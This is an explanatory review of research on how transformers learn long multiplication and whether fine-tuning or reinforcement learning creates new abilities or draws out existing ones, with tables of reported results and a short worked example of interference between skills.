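Bai and colleagues compared two small transformers of the same design, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. Both started from random weights and trained on the same 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with all numbers written units digit first. One was trained on only the questions and answers. It got under 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits in its answers were correct. It stopped improving after 13 passes through the data and was no better after 60. A larger model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer also stayed at around 1%.

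The other model learned through implicit chain of thought. At first, its training text showed the working between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, this would be 48 + 360, along with the sum so far, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working and continued training. Eventually only the question and answer remained, and the model had to produce the product directly. It got 100% of the test products right. A two-layer network therefore has enough capacity for four-digit multiplication, but training on answers alone didn't lead to the right weights.

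In both the small and the large answer-only models, the loss on the units, tens and leading digits fell almost to zero very early, and the loss on the hundreds digit fell later. The other four digits never improved much, even though they were by then the only ones still producing sizeable gradients, which meant that training was focused on them. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a state in which small changes to the weights no longer help. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also found that transformers started from both ends when learning to multiply numbers of 40 or 50 digits by a single digit.

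To find out what the stuck model was missing, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful model, each answer digit responded to the question digits it depends on, but in the stuck model some of these dependencies were missing for the middle digits. A linear probe also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model's activations than from the stuck model's.

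The successful model combines digits in two stages. To write the hundreds digit, for example, it needs the pairs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the carry from the tens column. In the first layer, each attention head focuses on one digit from each factor and stores a mixture of the two at its current position. At the position of b₀, one head combines a₂ and b₀. Later, at the position of b₂, one head combines a₁ and b₁ while another combines a₀ and b₂. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer collect the mixtures stored at these positions. These links resemble a tree, with the answer digit at the root and pairs of question digits at the tips.

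Each stored mixture is a weighted sum of two lists of numbers:

stored mixture ≈ α × (list for aᵢ) + (1 − α) × (list for bⱼ)

The mixture differs from pair to pair, so later parts of the network can use it to compute the product. The successful model also represents the ten digits with Fourier features, whereas the stuck model's activations show no obvious pattern.

This mechanism suggests why answers alone provide a weak training signal. Storing a pair in the first layer is useless until a head in the second layer retrieves it, and one pair out of four is little help in predicting the final digit. A small step towards the tree may therefore barely reduce the loss. When the training text contains the partial products, learning each part lowers the loss separately.

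### Withdrawing the steps

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, developed this way of removing the steps. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million weights, on 808,000 multiplication problems of each length. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
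| Steps kept and written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps gradually withdrawn | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

When trained on answers alone, GPT-2 Small did better at multiplying four-digit numbers than the 12-layer model of Bai and colleagues. GPT-2 Small had ten times as many training examples and had already been pretrained, and either difference could explain the gap.

At every stage, the loss covers whatever is left of the working:

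loss = −log p(remaining steps and answer | question)

Each stage requires only slightly more calculation than the last to be done without writing out the steps. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to imitate the internal activations of another model that wrote out its steps. Deng and colleagues report that this method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit products but only 10% on five-digit ones.

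Gradually removing the written working is fragile and slow. In tests on seven-digit products, training failed when 16 tokens were deleted per pass instead of eight, and deleting from the end of the working was much worse than deleting from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that the later steps are harder to do internally because they depend on the earlier ones. Of two runs on nine-digit products that differed only in their random seed, one solved the task and the other failed. The working for a nine-digit product takes 246 tokens, so removing it eight tokens at a time requires about 31 passes. But the finished model answers 11 times faster than one that writes everything out. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the steps internally.

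### Does multiplication need a signal for its steps?

Bai and colleagues checked their diagnosis by giving the model a hint about the running sum without any written working. They attached a simple linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum at each answer digit:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

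Here λ sets how much the hint counts. The two-layer model then got 99% of the products right, slightly short of the perfect accuracy mentioned in the paper's introduction. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it continued inwards and learned the hundred-thousands digit last.

These experiments show that a training signal for the intermediate steps is enough to teach multiplication in this set-up, but they cannot show that nothing else would work. The network is large enough for the task, yet it fails to learn it from answers alone and learns it with either of two quite different signals about the steps. Theory also supports the idea that such a signal is needed. Wies and colleagues proved in 2022 that some composite tasks that are unlearnable from end to end become learnable with supervision for the intermediate steps.

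The MathGLM models are a direct test of the stronger claim. In *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained them from scratch on 50 million arithmetic records. The records worked through long expressions one operation at a time, but they gave each product in a single step, as in 1234 × 7809 = 9636306, with no partial products or carries. The largest model, with 2 billion weights, got 94.9% of four-digit multiplications and 89.9% of five-digit multiplications right.

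The model must have learned something general about multiplication from the answers. Its accuracy levelled off at 95%, far above 1%, and memorisation can't explain that. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. Each record contained at most ten operations, so even if every operation had been a different five-digit product, the training data would have covered only about 6% of the pairs. Bai and colleagues cite this result as further evidence of failure because accuracy stopped improving at 95%.

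Larger models did better, particularly with longer numbers. Between the 10-million-weight and 2-billion-weight models, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 94.9% on four-digit products and from 41.6% to 89.9% on five-digit ones. Yet even the smallest of these models did far better than the 12-layer model of Bai and colleagues, so size cannot be the main reason for the difference. MathGLM also had hundreds of times more training records, including many problems with short numbers. A model can therefore get past the plateau without a training signal for the steps, although such a signal is an especially efficient way to do it.

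### Digit order, padding and easy problems

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, got better results than MathGLM with much less training data. They trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 multiplication problems with answers but no intermediate steps, and varied how the numbers were written. The problems mixed numbers of one to five digits.

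| Format | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Answer written backwards | 28% | 2% |
| Zeros added to make lengths equal | 73% | 59% |
| Both changes | 100% | 100% |

With both changes, 73866 × 1001 becomes 73866 × 01001, and the answer, 73939866, becomes 6689393700. Writing the answer backwards lets the model start with the units digit, which needs no carry, and use the digits it has already written to work out the next one. The added zeros put every column in a fixed position, so a short problem looks like a long one with mostly zeros. What the model learns from 00007 × 00006 then applies directly to the units column of a longer product. In a version with numbers of up to 15 digits, the model was at least 99% accurate for factors of up to 12 digits and got 84% of the 15-digit products right.

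Qiu and colleagues tested a similar set of changes on five-digit products. A deeper network got 1.6% right, and writing the answers backwards as well raised this to 8.7%. When they also increased the share of easy problems, in which only one digit of the multiplier could be nonzero, accuracy rose to 99.9%. None of these changes helped a single-layer network, apparently because it has nowhere to store intermediate results. A model trained on too large a share of easy problems also doesn't learn to solve the hard ones. They trained for only 2,000 steps, so some of the low scores might have risen with more training.

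These results help explain the plateau in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. Their numbers were already backwards and all the same length, and their 12-layer model was deep enough, but their data lacked easy problems. They do not report a run that included easy problems, but the experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that it might well have succeeded.

Sometimes an even smaller change is enough. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes transformers trained from scratch on four-digit multiplication without intermediate steps. A model with 4.8 million weights reached 89% accuracy with a space token between digits and 1% without. Without spaces, the middle columns never converged, as in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The successful models represent the carry into each column as an angle on a ring, and nearly all their remaining errors are off by one. The spaces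 may help by giving the network more positions at which to store intermediate results. Consistent with this, the carry for the fourth and fifth columns first forms at a neighbouring position in the answer.

Research on addition had already shown that number format matters. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained Google model, on just 1,000 sums. With numbers written normally, the 220-million-weight version barely learned to add two-digit numbers and got no five-digit sums right. The tokeniser was splitting numbers irregularly, for example 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2. Separating the digits helped up to a point. Labelling each digit with its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", raised accuracy to almost 100% for numbers of up to 15 digits. With enough training data,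 every format reached at least 97%. A good format therefore mainly reduces how many examples a model needs, which matters most in fine-tuning, where the data set is small.

### Teaching the model to write its steps

Developers who don't need an instant answer can let the model keep its working. Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on about a million arithmetic questions that they generated with a short program. The model learned to add, subtract and multiply by a single digit from answers alone. Four-digit by four-digit multiplication stayed at zero until they added the working, which for 397 × 4429 goes as follows:

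4429 × (300 + 90 + 7)
= 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7
= 1328700 + 398610 + 31003
= 1727310 + 31003
= 1758313

Each line uses only operations that the model can learn directly. With this working, Goat got 96.9% of four-digit products right, while GPT-4 at the time got about 5% right without any working. Even for two-digit multiplication, the model needed nearly ten passes through every possible product to reach 90% accuracy from answers alone, but only one pass to do about as well with the steps included.

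Liu and Low also fine-tuned Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same data, and all struggled, even with addition. Liu and Low attribute this to tokenisation, since LLaMA gives each digit its own token and these models don't. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause, but their explanation agrees with Nogueira and colleagues' findings. The type of network seems to matter less than training on the intermediate steps. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), a much simpler, non-transformer network matched Goat on four-digit multiplication after training on worked steps.

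The way the working is laid out can decide whether it helps. When Liu and Low left out one part of Goat's working at a time, splitting the smaller number and expanding the product turned out to be nearly dispensable, but adding the terms one by one was crucial. An October 2026 study ran into the same obstacle from the other side. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer models to write out partial products and then add them all in one line. For 983 × 43, a model correctly wrote

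36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9

but gave the total as 43992 instead of 42269. The best model got only 11.2% of products right, with factors of at most three digits. Kasliwal proposes adding two terms at a time but has not tested it. Goat's results from 2023 suggest that it would help, though Goat is a far larger model.

Models did better at division when the written working used small enough steps. Kasliwal first trained models to estimate large parts of the quotient at once, and one of them got 4% of a 25-problem test right. A model of the same design trained on ordinary long division, one digit at a time, got 56%. In a larger test, it solved 86.7% of 300 new problems with single-digit divisors, but only 9.4% of those with two-digit divisors. Kasliwal also changed the order of the training problems between the two runs, so the smaller steps may not explain all of the improvement. Each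 configuration ran only once, and the models generated tokens partly at random during testing, which makes errors more likely in a long calculation.

The same study shows that a fault in the training set-up can look like an inability to learn. When Kasliwal placed each problem in its own block of 256 tokens, 83% of the block was filler and overall accuracy fell from 40% to 1%. Packing several problems into each block solved this. A failed attempt to teach a skill is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot learn it, unless the researchers have ruled out such faults.

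### Numbers longer than those in training

None of these methods reliably produces a rule that works for numbers of any length. Nogueira and colleagues tried models with up to 3 billion weights and various amounts of data, and none learned an addition rule that works at every length. Goat trained on sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, and its accuracy declined steadily from 17 digits onwards. Kasliwal's final models got about 99% of sums with up to three digits right but none of 486 sums with four-digit numbers. The tokeniser may have contributed to that failure, since it turns many shorter numbers into a single token but splits four-digit numbers irregularly.

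A likely cause is that models learn where in the text to find each digit instead of learning which digits belong together. Shen and colleagues trained a model on sums of numbers with up to ten digits, with the working written out. Given longer numbers, the model skipped some digits and still wrote ten steps. Putting random spaces between the characters made fixed positions useless, and the model could then add slightly longer numbers. But padding with zeros works so well for multiplication because it fixes the positions, so the two methods conflict.

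Adding longer examples to the training data raises the length limit but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues continued training MathGLM on 50,000 records with numbers of up to 12 digits. On expressions that mixed several operations, the largest model's accuracy still fell from 85% with five-digit numbers to 41% with 12-digit numbers. A developer who adds multiplication by any of these methods should expect it to work only up to a certain length, and should find out what that length is.

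### Using a calculator instead

If only the correct product matters, a model can pass the calculation to a tool. By 2023, as Liu and Low note, researchers had built models that call an external calculator or write and run a short program. *IGC* (2025) builds a calculator into the language model itself. A chain of thought still depends on the model getting each intermediate calculation right, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out, and tools remove that weakness.

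A model with a tool only has to learn to recognise when a calculation is necessary, copy the numbers correctly and use the result, which is easier than learning to multiply. Its accuracy no longer depends on how well it can multiply by itself, and 50-digit numbers are hardly more difficult than five-digit ones. Most of the remaining errors are mistakes in using the tool, like those Bie and colleagues saw in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

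A tool also makes it harder to tell what a model can do on its own. Bai and colleagues note that some recent proprietary models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using one. To find out whether fine-tuning has added multiplication to a model's weights or removed it, researchers have to test the model without the tool.

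## Whether fine-tuning creates abilities or draws out existing ones

A model that multiplies better without a calculator after fine-tuning may have gained an ability that its weights did not support before (acquisition), or it may have become better at using one that they already supported (elicitation). Short fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of mathematics, seem to work mostly by elicitation. Training on problems slightly too hard for a model can produce new skills, usually by combining old ones.

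Developers need to know whether fine-tuning will create an ability or draw out an existing one. Drawing out an ability can take little time and compute, but it cannot add one that the model didn't learn in pretraining. If fine-tuning mainly changes which abilities a model uses, training a model to stop multiplying may leave it still able to multiply.

### The elicitation thesis

The argument that fine-tuning mostly elicits has two premises and a conclusion:

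1. Pretraining builds nearly all of a model's abilities.
2. Fine-tuning changes little inside the model.
3. Gains from fine-tuning are therefore mostly gains in access.

The main support for the claim that fine-tuning draws on abilities from pretraining is the breadth of the pretraining text. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that a model pretrained on a huge corpus is unlikely to lack every ability relevant to a new task. For example, pretraining had already supplied the features needed for addition in the number embeddings that Zhou and colleagues transplanted.

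However, a model can have relevant abilities without being able to do the task. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers, which nobody would expect the pretrained model to do. This took far more training than most fine-tuning involves, so the thesis that fine-tuning draws out existing abilities is more plausible for brief fine-tuning of broadly trained models.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the two premises alone, because a small internal change could connect two existing abilities and let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning is over whether to call the result a new skill.

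### Wrappers and revival

To see what fine-tuning does to an existing ability, researchers need to know exactly what the model could do beforehand. Jain and colleagues therefore used small transformers with simple, known skills. They made some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. They count a model as having a capability if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right result for every input in a stated range. A model can therefore have a capability that never shows in its answers.

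In the main experiment, pretraining taught a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and fine-tuning then taught it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count the a's and add 1 instead of counting the b's. This shortcut gives the right answer for four a's and five b's, but for four a's and nine b's it gives 5 instead of 9.

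When only one in a thousand counting examples in pretraining involved b's, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. It had kept its ability to count a's and learned a small adjustment on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. After fine-tuning with small gradient steps, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a's again and made it worse at counting b's. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the model's activations.

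Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count "a" again. For comparison, they taught the same task to a model that had learned only to count "b".

| Starting model | Steps needed to count a |
|---|---|
| Pretraining had covered b well | 100 to 1,000 |
| Pretraining had barely covered b | about 3,000 |
| Had never learned to count a | 4,500 |

In the models that had seen plenty of b, restoring the skill took between 2 and 22% as much training as teaching it from scratch, so fine-tuning had clearly only suppressed it. In the models that had barely seen b, it took about 67% as much. Jain and colleagues call the quick return of a skill "revival". The term fits the second case less well, although the wrapper's small size suggests that much of the old skill had survived.

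They also tested small models trained to write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The loss fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, while models that had never seen twists did not reach the same loss.

The second premise has good support, but only under certain conditions. With larger gradient steps, fine-tuning changed the models more, and the probes sometimes found less of the old skill. The experiments also provide more evidence on whether old skills survive than on whether new ones can form. In some runs, the model counted b poorly at first and came to do it properly during fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues themselves describe as learning the ability.

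### How arithmetic training improved another skill

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same pattern in a full-sized language model. They studied Llama-7B and Goat, a version of it that Liu and Low fine-tuned on arithmetic. Goat is also better than Llama-7B at entity tracking, which means remembering what a text has said about different things. In the test, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then must name the object in one of them. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

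Prakash and colleagues first identified the circuit, or set of components, that carries out this task in the original Llama-7B. They replaced the activations along one path at a time with those from a scrambled problem and looked for the paths where this most reduced the probability of the right answer. They found 72 attention heads. Some find the position of the relevant box in the text and pass it on, and others use that position to fetch the object.

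They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned models, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

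Llama-7B's original circuit performs better inside the models fine-tuned on arithmetic than the whole of Llama-7B does. Copying activations from a fine-tuned model into the corresponding parts of Llama-7B also improved Llama-7B, mainly by providing better information about position. Arithmetic training had evidently strengthened an existing mechanism.

Prakash and colleagues emphasise that the 72 heads recover 88 to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. This figure overstates the old circuit's role in the improvement, because most of that accuracy predates fine-tuning. Goat gained 16 percentage points, and the old circuit alone accounts for 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning therefore brought more components into the task as well as improving the existing ones.

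### Pass@k

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for the thesis, since the model learns from its own attempts and might discover something new. A higher score after training cannot settle the question, because the original model may have been able to find the same answers occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p,

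pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%.

Researchers compute a benchmark's pass@k by averaging over its problems, so a model can score higher than another model at one value of k and lower at a different value. Suppose a base model, which has only been pretrained, has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 60%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 60%.

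### Evidence that base models already reach the answers

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

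They also checked whether the base models were likely to write the trained models' solutions, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A low value means that the model assigns the text a high probability. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the more probable of the base model's own solutions. This test used only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

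A high pass@k could come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school word problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 out of 25. Results were similar in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) still objects to judging by the final answer alone, and proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, that also requires correct reasoning. The objection matters most for problems with short answers, which a model can easily guess in hundreds of tries.

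*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that fine-tuning draws out existing abilities, based on tests of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 word problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries, with an average success rate of 23.5% per try. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, but longer training also brought a modest improvement in reasoning.

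*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic to control which methods a model had learned. The numbers from 0 to 10 had random code names, and each calculation kept only the remainder after division by 11. Half the problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, and the rest did the reverse. The researchers taught some copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B to work forwards through the steps, some to work backwards, and some to choose between the two at random.

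Models that knew only the forward method, only the backward method, or both all got about 80% of problems with two to five steps right. After reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% on these harder problems and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. No new method appeared in any run, possibly because the training included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

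Even Yue and colleagues limit the elicitation thesis to current methods of reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether much longer training would change the result. They do not extend the thesis to distillation, here training on worked solutions from a stronger model, which raised pass@k at every value of k they tested.

### Problems that the base model could not solve

Mathematics and programming are common in pretraining text, which makes them a poor place to look for new skills. Problems that the base model never solves are a better place, but they are hard to learn from. Many of these studies use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

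advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, and training makes the right ones more probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 0.1%, a group of eight contains a right answer less than 1% of the time.

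In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into programming problems with a new syntax that no model could have seen in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, rewarding the model for the share of test cases its program passed. After this warm-up, they rewarded only fully correct programs. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved almost every problem. In experiments on other programming tasks, skills learned by reinforcement learning carried over to harder versions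 and to some combinations, but rarely to problems that required a different kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why different studies reach opposite conclusions. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on these and on longer problems, by up to 42%.

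Reinforcement learning also depended on a small amount of earlier exposure, though pretraining did not have to teach the finished skill. When Zhang and colleagues presented the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar kind of story, reinforcement learning did not help if that kind of story had made up 0 or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it worked well at 1%.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed a model developing new methods. They pretrained it to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, it began to make such reductions in one move, although its pretraining data had contained only single-rule moves. By about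 12,500 training steps, these shortcuts were more common than single-rule moves.

On the two hardest sets of problems, the base model never succeeded in 1,024 tries, while the trained model solved many within 16. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the base model, because solutions were limited to 256 tokens, too few for the step-by-step route. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of these problems step by step. But the trained model's shortcuts were new, and it used them repeatedly on different problems.

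### New skills from old ones

These shortcuts combine moves the model already knew, which is how supporters of acquisition generally expect new skills to form. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with functions that transform strings. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to apply two functions it already knew one after the other. The model could then also combine pairs it had not practised, and more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

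Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied composition in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player must combine all the given numbers to reach a target, as in 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 = 16. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, Qwen2.5 models solved 68 to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45% of puzzles with six within 32 tries.

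Longer puzzles might only require more of the same steps, so Park and colleagues also tested new structures. They removed from the training data every puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C, and all four-number extensions of that form. The model still learned to use these forms. The base model could already write such expressions, but it rarely used them for the right puzzles, even with 512 times as many tries as training allowed. Training mainly added the ability to recognise when a form is useful, which one could describe as either a new skill or better access to an old one.

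The structure of a solution also affected how well the models learned it. For four-number puzzles with division as the main operation, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it used expressions like (A + B) ÷ (C + D), but 61% when it used expressions like A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). In the harder form, the model must write "A ÷" before it has worked out the part in parentheses.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, combined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. For example, "What is 3 × 4?" and "What is 5 + 9?" could become "Let X be 3 × 4, and let Y be 7 less than X. What is Y + 9?" They trained models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three problems. The table compares these models with models trained on the original, separate problems.

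| Model size (weights) | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The link between the problems was essential. When Xu and colleagues placed two problems side by side without linking them, a model with 4 billion weights did worse on standard tests than after ordinary training. The models solved chains of three problems after practising only pairs, which is good evidence of generalisation. But these scores are averages over single tries, so they do not show whether the models could have solved the chains before this training if given hundreds of tries.

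Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to modify data structures such as lists and search trees. They trained one group on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little improvement on sequences, but training on sequences also improved single operations. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On these tasks, models trained on single operations performed each operation almost perfectly, but their performance on whole tasks quickly fell to nearly zero as length increased.

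He and colleagues give two reasons: errors accumulate over a long sequence, and the intermediate results in a long task can differ from anything in the single exercises. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. These findings are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose models had practised some combinations.

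Training on combinations that are too hard does not help either. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Training first on solved examples of combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. This suggests teaching long multiplication with whole problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

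### An experiment to separate the two views

A decisive test would start from a skill that pretraining certainly did not teach. Researchers could pretrain a model on fully controlled text that includes addition and single-digit products but no multiplication of larger numbers. They would then test the base model on products of two six-digit numbers, whose 11- or 12-digit answers are too long to guess. The model would get thousands of tries at each problem, with worked examples in the prompt and enough room to write out every step. After reinforcement learning, the researchers would test the model on new products and examine its working.

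If fine-tuning only draws out existing abilities, the base model should solve nearly everything the trained model solves when given enough tries, and worked examples in the prompt should provide much of the gain. If fine-tuning builds a new skill, the trained model should reliably solve problems that the base model failed in thousands of tries, using steps or combinations the base model did not produce. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues come closest to testing these predictions, since both controlled the pretraining data. Both favour the view that training builds new skills for problems beyond the base model's normal range. Their main models were small and their tasks artificial, but Abdulsalam and colleagues also found a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that simplified logical circuits.

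Even this test would not fully settle the question. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with enough tries it would eventually write any solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. A model with a success rate of about 0.3% could still fail all 1,024 tries. The two views therefore differ by degree, and it helps to ask how much training a model needs as well as what it can do at the start. A model that becomes reliable after only a few training steps probably had most of the skill already.

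### Knowing a fact and using it

New facts are a clearer case of acquisition, because a model cannot derive them. But a model can learn a fact without being able to use it. Dai, Rao and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026). They fine-tuned six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights each, on biomedical and academic facts that the models could rarely recall beforehand.

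After fine-tuning, the models correctly answered 97 to almost 100% of direct questions about single facts, but only 5 to 18% of questions that required two facts in sequence. For example, to say which drug targets the proteins found in embryos, a model had to combine the fact that the protein IGFBP3 is found in embryos with the fact that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. When the models had to find something that two facts had in common, they were right 77 to 98% of the time.

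Dai and colleagues suspected that the models stored the new facts in layers where the reasoning process could not use them. To test this, they copied the model's internal representation of a question's subject, such as "embryo", from one layer into another layer of the same model. This added no information, but accuracy on two-step questions rose to between 18 and 54%. On the biomedical facts, for example, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12 to 50%. The models still got many questions wrong, and these figures are upper limits because the researchers chose the layers that worked best.

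The training loss may explain why a model can recall a fact but fail to use it in multi-step reasoning. Once the model can recall the fact, the loss on that fact is close to zero, and so is the gradient. Further training then does little to move the information to layers where multi-step reasoning could use it. Dai and colleagues added a training objective that makes the representation in a middle layer resemble the one in a deeper layer. It improved two-step answers in all four models they tested and nearly doubled accuracy for Qwen2.5, without harming recall.

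Later training can also make memorised facts more useful. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a two-stage method in which models first memorise facts by rote and then learn to generalise from them. A developer who adds facts by fine-tuning should therefore test the model on questions that combine several of them, since a model can recall nearly all the facts and still fail most such questions.

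## What training one skill does to the others

Training a model on one skill usually changes its other skills too, because they share weights. Researchers call this interference, or catastrophic forgetting when an earlier skill collapses. The damage is often smaller than test scores indicate, because the affected skill may be suppressed rather than lost. How much a model forgets depends heavily on the step size. Training on examples of the model's earlier behaviour alongside the new task prevents most forgetting, provided the model has spare capacity.

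### Interference with two weights

Imagine a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 1. Its losses on two skills are:

subtraction loss = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

multiplication loss = (2w₁ + w₂ − 5)²

At the start, the subtraction loss is 0 and the multiplication loss is 4. The gradient of the multiplication loss is (−8, −4), so a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 1.8 and 1.4. The multiplication loss falls to 0, but the subtraction loss rises to 1.44.

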